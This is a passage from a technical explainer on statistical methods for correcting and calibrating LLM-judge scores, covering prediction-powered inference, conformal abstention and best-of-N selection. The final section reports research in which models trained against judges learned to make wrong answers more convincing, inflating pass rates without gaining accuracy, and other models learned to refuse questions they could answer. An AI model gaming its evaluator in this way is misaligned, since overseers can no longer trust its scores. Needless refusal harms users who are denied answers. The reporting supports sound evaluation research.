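For the example judge, this means 76 bad and 124 good outputs, which narrows the margin from 6.3 to 6.0 points. The company can only do this if it can easily get outputs that it already knows to be good or bad, such as answers to questions that have an answer key. Otherwise, it would have to label about 330 randomly sampled outputs to find 76 bad ones.

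Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and people's votes on 10% of the pairs served as labels. The correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only models whose win rates were far apart.

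### When labels alone do better

The company could also ignore the judge's verdicts and report the share of its 200 labeled outputs that are good. The margin of error would be 5.8 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's 6.3.

The comparison is easy to work out when sensitivity and specificity are both q and the labels are a random sample of m outputs. Labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. With m₁ = θm and m₀ = (1 − θ)m, and with a huge number of judged outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate simplifies to q(1 − q)/[m(2q − 1)²]. The judge therefore helps only if

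θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

q has to be above 0.85 for a model whose outputs are good half of the time, above 0.89 if 80% are good, and above 0.93 if 90% are good. The threshold rises because a better model's human labels vary less, which makes labels alone harder to beat. According to Lee and colleagues' conference poster, none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena had reached the region where the correction clearly beats labels alone, though stronger judges came closer.

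This is partly because the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labels are a random sample, the share of good outputs among them also estimates θ, but the formula doesn't use it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines judge scores with a sample of human labels. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People grade a random 100 of these and pass 74, while the judge passes 78 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 4 points higher than the human rate, so the estimate for all outputs is 80 − 4 = 76%.

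The same sum can be written as 74 + (80 − 78). The human graders' figure is the starting point, and the judge's verdicts show that the sample happened to be slightly worse than the whole. A later version, PPI++, gives this adjustment a weight λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 the estimate is 76%, and with λ = 0 it is 74%, which is the estimate from the human labels alone. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to quality, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

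For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the best λ is about 0.72. With 200 random labels and 10,000 judged outputs, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 4.6 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.72 | 4.3 |

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI++ to estimate what share of the first four products shown for a query are relevant, for search engines at Amazon. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, grades one product at a time, so they averaged its probabilities over the four products to score each query. On a public dataset with 30 labelled queries, the standard error fell from 4.45 points with labels alone to 3.50, about the same reduction as labelling 18 more queries would have given. The size of this gain is uncertain, because another table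 in the paper gives 4.45 instead of 3.50 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no gain.

They also used the method before a launch to compare two candidate systems for rewriting customers' queries on an Indian shopping app, where many queries mix Hindi and English. Engineers had time to label only 100 queries, and the judge graded another 8,400. Under a strict definition of relevance, the second system scored slightly higher on the first four results when only the judge's grades were used, but the corrected estimate put the first system ahead by 0.9 points. In a live test, the first system raised daily sales by 4.1% and the second by 1.7%.

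The live test agrees with the corrected estimate but is weak evidence for the method. The first system already scored 2.1 points higher on the 100 human labels alone. When Divekar and Majumder counted only the first result or the first two, the corrected estimates put the second system ahead by 0.2 and 0.1 points. All of these differences are small for 100 labelled queries.

### Labels from an older or different set of outputs

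Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Companies often have older labels instead, and the share of good outputs may have changed since the labeling.

Suppose the judge still passes 80% of the new outputs and 77% of all the new outputs are good, but only half of the outputs in the old labelled set were good. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.95 and 0.70. On the old set it passed 62.5% of outputs, 12.5 points more than the human graders did.

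| Method | What it takes from the old labels | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 | 77% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | The judge is 12.5 points too generous | 67.5% |
| Recalibrated verdicts | 76% of passed and 7% of failed outputs were good | 62% |

Only Rogan–Gladen stays correct when the base rate changes, because the change doesn't affect sensitivity and specificity but does affect the other two quantities. Lee and colleagues found the same when they varied the share of good outputs in the labelled set from 25% to 75% in simulations. They present this as the main reason to prefer the older estimator despite its higher variance.

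The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change as well. A new model may make fewer crude mistakes and more subtle ones, so a judge that caught 70% of the old model's bad outputs may catch only 50% of the new model's. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and includes a version for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output. Grouping works only if the error rates are stable within each group, and each group needs its own labels.

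### A stress test of the corrections

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when judges perform poorly or treat systems differently. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate.

J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. An error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes 1.5 points in the estimate with the example judge's J of 0.65, and 10 points with a J of 0.10. The variance grows with 1/J², so at a J of 0.10 the same precision would take roughly 40 times as many labels, or more if the judge's verdicts are also noisier. At a J of zero, the pass rate is the same whatever the share of good outputs, so no number of labels can make it informative. Fiedler cites a 2003 veterinary study showing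 that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

Fiedler tested the methods on real answers by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points on biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods estimated this lead as follows.

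| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. As in the example with systems A and B, applying one shared correction to both models enlarged the error in the raw comparison. The corrected difference had the wrong sign, and its interval did not show this. Correcting each model separately removed most of the bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at three times the true size, and its interval also missed the true value.

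A company could have spotted this problem in advance, because the interval for the difference between the two J values was far from zero. The same check would have missed the problem on mathematics, where the interval included zero. The two models were practically tied there, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. A labelled sample may be too small to reveal a difference in J that is large enough to distort the comparison.

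Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system with a confidence interval, justifying any use of shared labels, and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low. When each model had its own labels, PPI++ was the most dependable of the methods tested. Fiedler's findings are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, whose guarantee assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows how badly the correction can go wrong when this is assumed across models without checking.

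### How many labels a judge can save

With the best possible λ and a very large number of outputs graded by the judge, m human labels are as good as m/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the judge in the table above, ρ² is 0.47, so 200 labels are as good as about 376 without it. Making them as good as 600 would require a correlation of 0.82.

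*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model's answers are right 80% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.26, so the judge saves only about a quarter of the labels.

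The condition matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any judge available to grade them. A judge can do better than the limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the judge has information the model lacked, such as an answer key. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

The judge can't replace human labels. Evaluating a leading model with 20 labels and a million judge verdicts will be at best about as precise as using 40 labels alone. Halving the labelling cost is still worthwhile when experts charge by the hour.

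### Recalibration and scale matching

Many judges give ratings instead of verdicts, and researchers use the word "calibration" for two ways of adjusting them. Recalibration uses outputs rated by both the judge and humans. For example, it replaces a judge's rating of 4 with the average human rating of the outputs that the judge rated 4. Scale matching only makes the overall distribution of the judge's ratings resemble that of the human ratings, without comparing the two ratings of each output.

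The difference is clearest when the judge's ratings are worthless. Suppose people rate 100 essays, giving 50 a 2 and 50 a 4. The judge also gives 50 of each score, but its ratings are unrelated to the human ratings.

| | Human rating 2 | Human rating 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rating 2 | 25 essays | 25 essays |
| Judge rating 4 | 25 essays | 25 essays |

The judge's ratings and the human ratings have the same distribution, so scale matching changes nothing. But their correlation is zero, and an essay that the judge rates 4 is as likely to have a human rating of 2 as of 4. Recalibration would correctly give every essay a 3, because the judge's ratings don't help predict the human ratings.

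**Quantile matching.** A common form of scale matching lines up the two distributions by rank. If 30% of the judge's ratings are 3 or lower and 30% of the human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 from the judge becomes a 2. In symbols, with F_J and F_H for the shares of judge and human ratings at or below a given value, a judge rating j becomes

F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version of quantile matching that updates after every new label. They compared it with 16 other methods on five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, and it ranked first overall. It reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 levels, and raised the share of exact matches with human ratings from about 42% to 55%.

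Judges often use the scale more harshly or more leniently than people do, and quantile matching brought their ratings closer to the human ones by removing that difference. The judges did not get better at telling good outputs from bad, since the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after, across all methods. Quantile matching applies an increasing map, which can't reorder outputs, and the methods that could reorder them didn't improve the ranking either.

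Judge ratings matched to the human scale can still predict human ratings poorly. If the matched ratings have the same mean and variance as the human ratings, and the two have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, the error equals the variance, so giving every output the average human rating would do just as well. The best linear recalibration pulls the judge ratings towards the mean, which reduces the error to 1 − ρ² times the variance, or 0.75 times the variance at a correlation of 0.5.

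**Conversation scores.** Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, wanted to make different judges' scores comparable. They chose 32 conversations between strangers, whose participants had said in a survey how well the conversation went. Any new judge scores these 32, and a linear formula then gives its scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human ones:

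new score = human mean + (human SD / judge's SD) × (judge's score − judge's mean).

The researchers applied the formula, without refitting it, to 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. The formula had never been fitted to conversations of this kind, but it still reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions by a factor of roughly 3 to 5, bringing the judges closer to a common scale.

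But the scores were a poor guide to which conversations had gone well. When human raters compared two conversations on whether the agent completed the task, other raters agreed with them 84% of the time. Always picking the shorter conversation matched the raters' choice 65% of the time. No judge matched it more often than that, and several did worse than chance. A company might take similar averages from five judges after scale matching as confirmation, but the matching itself produced much of the similarity.

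**Score gaps as win rates.** Recalibration can also start from the difference between two scores. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) studied 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored between 0 and 1. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.39) with the reference scores. But when two answers got different scores, the higher-scoring one was better 73.6% of the time.

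Sood therefore fits a logistic curve that converts the score gap between two systems' answers into the chance that one system's answer is better. A lead of 0.10 corresponds to a chance of about 60%. Averaging these chances over many prompts estimates how often that system beats the other. The estimate is right if the curve holds for those prompts and systems, which again requires labels from the same question distribution.

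This evidence is limited in two ways. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so any errors the judge shares with GPT-5 count as correct. Also, in a small test that compared answers to the same prompt, the judge picked the better answer in 22 of the 26 pairs it didn't score as ties. It was right on all 18 pairs that included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system, but on only four of the other eight.

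### Weak judges in a recalibrated panel

A company can also use labels to combine several judges' scores into one probability. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that keeping only the most accurate judges, as is usually advised, can be a mistake when the goal is a good probability.

Suppose judges compare two answers that are equally likely to be the better one, and their errors are independent. A vote from a judge who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is better by p/(1 − p). This factor is 7/3 for a judge who is right 70% of the time. It equals 1, leaving the odds unchanged, only when the judge is right exactly half the time. For a judge who is right 30% of the time, the factor is 3/7, so a vote for the first answer is evidence for the second, as strong as a vote for the second from a judge who is right 70% of the time.

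If a judge that is right 80% of the time picks the first of two answers, that vote alone gives the answer a 0.80 probability of being correct. If another judge, right 30% of the time, picks the second answer, the odds for the first rise from 4 to 9.3 and its probability to 0.90. If that judge also picks the first answer, the probability falls to 0.63, although a simple majority vote would count the agreement as support.

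Li proves that adding a judge never worsens the expected Brier score or log loss of the combined probability if the judges' error rates are known. In practice, the company must estimate these rates from labels. LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a formula that treats their votes as independent will produce overconfident probabilities. Recalibrating the combined score on labelled examples can correct much of this overconfidence.

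Li tested the idea on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges each. Before recalibration, keeping the five most accurate judges gave better results than using all of them. On JudgeBench, for example, accuracy was 79.3% with five judges and 73.9% with all 38. After recalibration, using all judges gave a lower log loss than using the top five on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, it was 0.006 with all judges, compared with 0.013 with five.

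These losses are suspiciously low. Each wrong pick adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so the panel of all judges, which averages 0.016 on JudgeBench, can be wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. Recalibrating a single score wouldn't normally raise accuracy from 74% to almost 98%. It could if nearly all the labels had the same value, because the fitted map could then return that value regardless of the judges' scores. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges is therefore better supported than the measured gains, and a company should compare the full panel with a smaller one on its own labels, with the two answers in each pair in random order.

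## Acting on a single score: thresholds, abstention and escalation

A corrected average shows how good a model's outputs are overall, but a refund system has to approve or refuse each request on its own score. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to wrongly approve a request compared with wrongly refusing one.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a refund request has probability p of being valid. Approving it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing it is a mistake with probability p. If a wrong approval costs c_A and a wrong refusal costs c_R, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_A for approving and pc_R for refusing. Approving is at least as cheap when (1 − p)c_A ≤ pc_R, which means

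p ≥ c_A / (c_A + c_R).

If a wrong approval has a loss of 9 and a wrong refusal has a loss of 1, the threshold for approval is 0.9. A request with a 0.95 probability of being acceptable passes, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for approving it and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for refusing it.

The rule only works if the score is close to the true rate. When Jev gave search results a relevance score above 0.9, only 66% of them were relevant. If only 66% of requests scored 0.95 were valid, each approval would cost 0.34 × 9 = 3.06 on average and each refusal 0.66. Following the rule would then cost the company more than four times as much as refusing all these requests.

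Abstention adds another option, such as passing the request to a person. If a check costs 0.30 and the person always decides correctly, approving without a check has a lower expected cost than checking only when 9(1 − p) is below 0.30, which means p is above about 0.967. Refusing without a check has a lower expected cost than checking only when p is below 0.30. Requests with p between these two values should go to the person. A check that cost more than 0.90 would never be worthwhile, because the better of approving and refusing has an expected cost of at most 0.90, at p = 0.9. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

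### What different decisions require

Not every decision needs calibrated probabilities.

| Decision | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Take the k highest-scoring cases | Their order |
| Approve everything above one fixed threshold | Which side of the threshold each case belongs on |
| Predict costs, vary the threshold from case to case, or combine the score with other evidence | The probabilities |

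A team that has time to check 50 tickets a day can take the 50 with the highest scores, even if the probabilities are far off.

Large calibration errors can be harmless at a single threshold. Suppose a classifier returns only two scores, 0.95 and 0.60, and the true rates are 0.92 and 0.85. The lower score is 25 percentage points off, but at a threshold of 0.9 the classifier makes the same decisions as a calibrated one. If the cost of a wrong approval then falls from 9 to 5, while a wrong refusal still costs 1, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. The company should now approve the requests that score 0.60, but it will still refuse them if it relies on the scores, because 0.60 is below the new threshold. A test at one threshold therefore doesn't show that the scores will work at another.

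Errors in a score also carry over when a program combines it with other evidence. Suppose a fraud alert appears a quarter as often on valid requests as on invalid ones, whatever the score. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the request is valid, and the alert lowers them to 4.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. If the true rate of valid requests at that score is 0.66, the alert lowers the odds from 1.94 to 0.49, or a probability of 0.33.

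### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, defined calibration in terms of the decisions that people make with a classifier. They start from a set of loss functions, each of which gives the cost of every action under every outcome. For each loss function ℓ, there is a rule δ that picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the predicted probabilities. The classifier is decision calibrated for the set if, for every loss function and every rule in the set with the same possible actions,

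average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ) = average of ℓ(Y, δ),

where Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and Y is the real outcome. In words, the average cost that a user calculates from the predictions is the average cost that the user will pay.

Users therefore can't do better by borrowing a rule designed for another loss function in the set. The rule designed for their own loss function has the lowest predicted loss, and every rule's predicted loss equals its actual loss.

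Weaker forms of calibration are decision calibration for a small set of loss functions. Confidence calibration, which concerns only the top answer, is enough for a user who either accepts the answer or abstains, if every wrong answer has the same loss. In the earlier ticket example, answers with a score of 0.8 were right on 90 of 100 "billing" tickets and 70 of 100 "technical" ones. If every misrouted ticket has a loss of 1, the predicted and actual total losses are both 40. If a ticket wrongly sent to the technical team has a loss of 5 instead of 1, the predicted total is 20 + 100 = 120, but the actual total is 10 + 150 = 160.

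Calibrating the full list of class probabilities would cover every loss function, but the number of labelled examples this takes can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration, which covers users who choose among a limited number of actions, needs far fewer. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

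The definition concerns averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee about individual decisions. It also covers only decision rules that use the predicted probabilities alone, so a company that treats damage and delay messages differently at the same score needs calibration within each of those groups.

### Trust or Escalate

A company can also use labelled cases to choose a threshold directly, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for LLM judges that compare two answers. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise a stronger judge takes over. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

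The method estimates confidence by imitating a panel of human annotators. The researchers give the judge a few comparisons, usually five, that one annotator has labelled, and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the probabilities the judge gives each answer. If five simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74.

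With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced ECE from 0.217 for the judge's ordinary label probabilities to 0.095. When the researchers assigned the labels in the examples at random, ECE still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the annotators' opinions. Averaging over several prompts may explain much of it.

The researchers take a calibration set, usually 500 pairs with human labels, and start with a very strict threshold such as 0.999. They count the verdicts that pass it and the share of those that disagree with the human majority, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold slightly and repeat until the bound is no longer below the target, then use the last threshold that met the target.

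The bound allows for the possibility that a small sample shows less disagreement than the true rate by chance. If the target is at most 10% disagreement with 90% confidence, and 100 verdicts pass the threshold, at most five may disagree with the humans, because six would push the bound above 10%. With no disagreements, 22 accepted verdicts are enough for a 10% target and 45 for a 5% target.

Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order avoids this. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too low only if it first passes the highest of the bad thresholds, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

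**Guarantee.** For a target disagreement rate α and an allowed failure probability δ, the result is

P(judge agrees with humans | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the calibration set. The first probability refers to new pairs from the same distribution as the calibration set. With three judges, each threshold gets a third of δ, and the researchers set the later thresholds only on pairs that the earlier judges passed on.

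The researchers tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets, and counted how often the accepted verdicts reached the target agreement. Coverage is the share of pairs that receive a verdict.

| Method | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: splits that reached 90% | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: splits that reached 85% |
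|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, using the target itself as the confidence threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the confidence bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set fails about half of the time, because the error rate observed there is often slightly below the true rate. Using the bound raises the success rate to the guaranteed 90% and reduces coverage only slightly.

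The cascade gave no verdict on 37% to 44% of pairs. On Chatbot Arena, human annotators agreed with one another less on these pairs (81.5%) than on the accepted ones (90.2%). The accepted pairs are therefore easier than average, and a ranking of models based on them could differ from one based on all pairs. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of pairs.

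In Rao and Callison-Burch's replay, cascades gained little because the judges made the same mistakes. The guarantee here still holds when judges share mistakes, because the error rate, measured against human labels, includes them. But fewer verdicts can pass at the target error rate, so coverage falls.

### Conformal and risk-controlled judges

More recent methods use conformal prediction, which turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. They assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

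*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks a judge to compare two answers in both orders, averages the probabilities, and accepts the verdict if the average is far enough from 0.5. To set the threshold for a target error rate of 10%, it adds 0.1 to a running total for each accepted verdict that is right and subtracts 0.9 for each that is wrong. It uses the loosest threshold that gives a total of at least 1 on the calibration set.

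With 100 accepted verdicts, this allows nine errors (9.1 − 8.1 = 1), compared with five in *Trust or Escalate*. It allows more because the 10% limit only holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular set can have a higher error rate. A company that calibrates once and then relies on the result for months may prefer the stricter bound.

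On three benchmarks with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 9.8% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong, and coverage ranged from 54% on MT-Bench to 94% on RewardBench. Thresholding the judge's raw confidence at 0.9 instead gave error rates of 18.4% on MT-Bench and 14.5% on Chatbot Arena.

A judge that is unsure whether a factual answer is right can also search the web and try again before it abstains, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). This method needs one threshold before the search and another after it. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage, which may have done well on the calibration set only by chance. The paper therefore also reports a more cautious version that corrects for this selection.

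### Single cases and shifted questions

A 10% error rate among accepted verdicts is an average, so the chance that any one verdict is wrong may be much higher or lower. In the first refund inbox, the rate of mistaken approvals was 30% overall but 50% on delay messages. *ConformalGuard* (2026) limits false alarms by language-model classifiers, but it states that it doesn't guarantee fairness between subgroups or the share of true cases caught.

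Reviewers need to sample accepted cases as well as deferred ones, or they will miss labels that were wrongly accepted. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two judges looked for the record that matched each merchant, and people were to review the cases the system deferred. The system wrongly accepted 46 "no match" labels. Neither judge had found a record for 43 of them, and none of the 46 was in the review queue.

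The guarantees also depend on the question distribution. When *ConformalGuard* calibrated a classifier on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models as decision models, chose thresholds with a sequential test like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, and then changed the questions. Some tests used new subjects, some changed how common each answer was, and others reordered, reworded or added options. Each model had 27 tests, one for each of nine changes in each of three training runs. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers.

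| Score used for the threshold | Tests above 10%, 0.6 billion parameters | Tests above 10%, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned estimate of the error risk | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The learned estimate also uses the number of options and the gap between the two most probable ones. Saeed and colleagues suggest that it transfers better because the same top probability means something different with 4 options than with 77. The tests share many items, so the counts are only a rough guide.

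No threshold helps when a model's confidence is uninformative. On a set of banking requests and a set of financial news, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong among the 5% it was most confident in. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that any answer would be wrong, their full system with the larger model still answered 59% of the questions.

A stricter target can also leave few or no answers to accept. With a 5% target, the full system almost never exceeded the target on shifted questions, but only because it answered 0.0% of them with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. Reports of a low error rate therefore need to include the coverage.

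Jung and colleagues got better results with a milder change. They calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots, tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of splits. But both groups came from the same site, so the users' questions and the way people rated the answers probably changed little.

### Picking the best of many outputs

Companies often generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest judge score. For this to work, the judge only has to rank the outputs correctly, but the highest score will usually overstate that output's quality.

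A judge's score reflects both real quality and error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum, then

expected quality − average quality = reliability × (score − average score).

If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.5, an output that scores 2 points above the average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, because some outputs get such a score by being good and others because the judge overrates them.

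The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. Suppose quality and judge error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives a reliability of 0.5. The table shows averages, in points above the mean.

| Outputs compared | Top score | True quality of the output with the top score | True quality of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

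Choosing the highest-scoring output helps with either four or a hundred candidates, but the judge overrates the winner by 0.73 points with four and by 1.77 with a hundred, even though its errors average zero over all outputs. Recalibration would correct this by halving each score's distance from the average, without changing which output wins.

Scores used to choose between answers to the same prompt must be reliable among those answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer with the top score achieved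 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. That test included some deliberately bad answers, which were easy to reject, and the gains were less consistent when there were four candidates.

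### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the model that produces the outputs. If a judge's verdict is the reward, training makes every kind of output the judge accepts more common, including wrong answers that look right. The judge may stay the same, but developers checked its scores on outputs from before training, which come from a different distribution than the new ones.

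The difference between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed − accuracy × share of right answers failed.

Training can raise the pass rate without raising accuracy by making the model's wrong answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems against their own verdicts, with little room for written reasoning. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every right answer, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 92.5%. A company that corrected the final pass rate using the error rates from before training would conclude that 83% of the answers were right. Using several judges helped only partly, because a strict panel of three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

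Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) found in 814 training runs that a judge can also do harm by being too strict. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

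At the obvious probability threshold of 0.5, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question. The researchers then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers, which required a probability above 0.98. The judge now rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

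Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of the answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals that it could name before training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

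To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed them by hand and left the others unchanged. With a grader as lenient as the answer key, the model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges doubted the same answers.

The problem did not show up in the usual summary figures. Models trained with strict judges refused about as many questions they could answer as models trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions), but the judges' rejections were concentrated in particular kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections by kind before training and refusals by kind afterwards. The experiments covered only short factual answers, so the effect may differ for longer texts.

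Better judges reduce these problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which compared 12 pairs of judges and trained models, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply. A judge can also stay calibrated while a model trains against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's calibrated probability as the reward and measured an ECE of 0.074 on the answers the model gave during training, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary label readout from the same base model. The average calibrated reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. The researchers could check this because an answer key covered all 25,600 answers in each run. For tasks without an answer key, people would have to label a sample of the model's new outputs as training proceeds.
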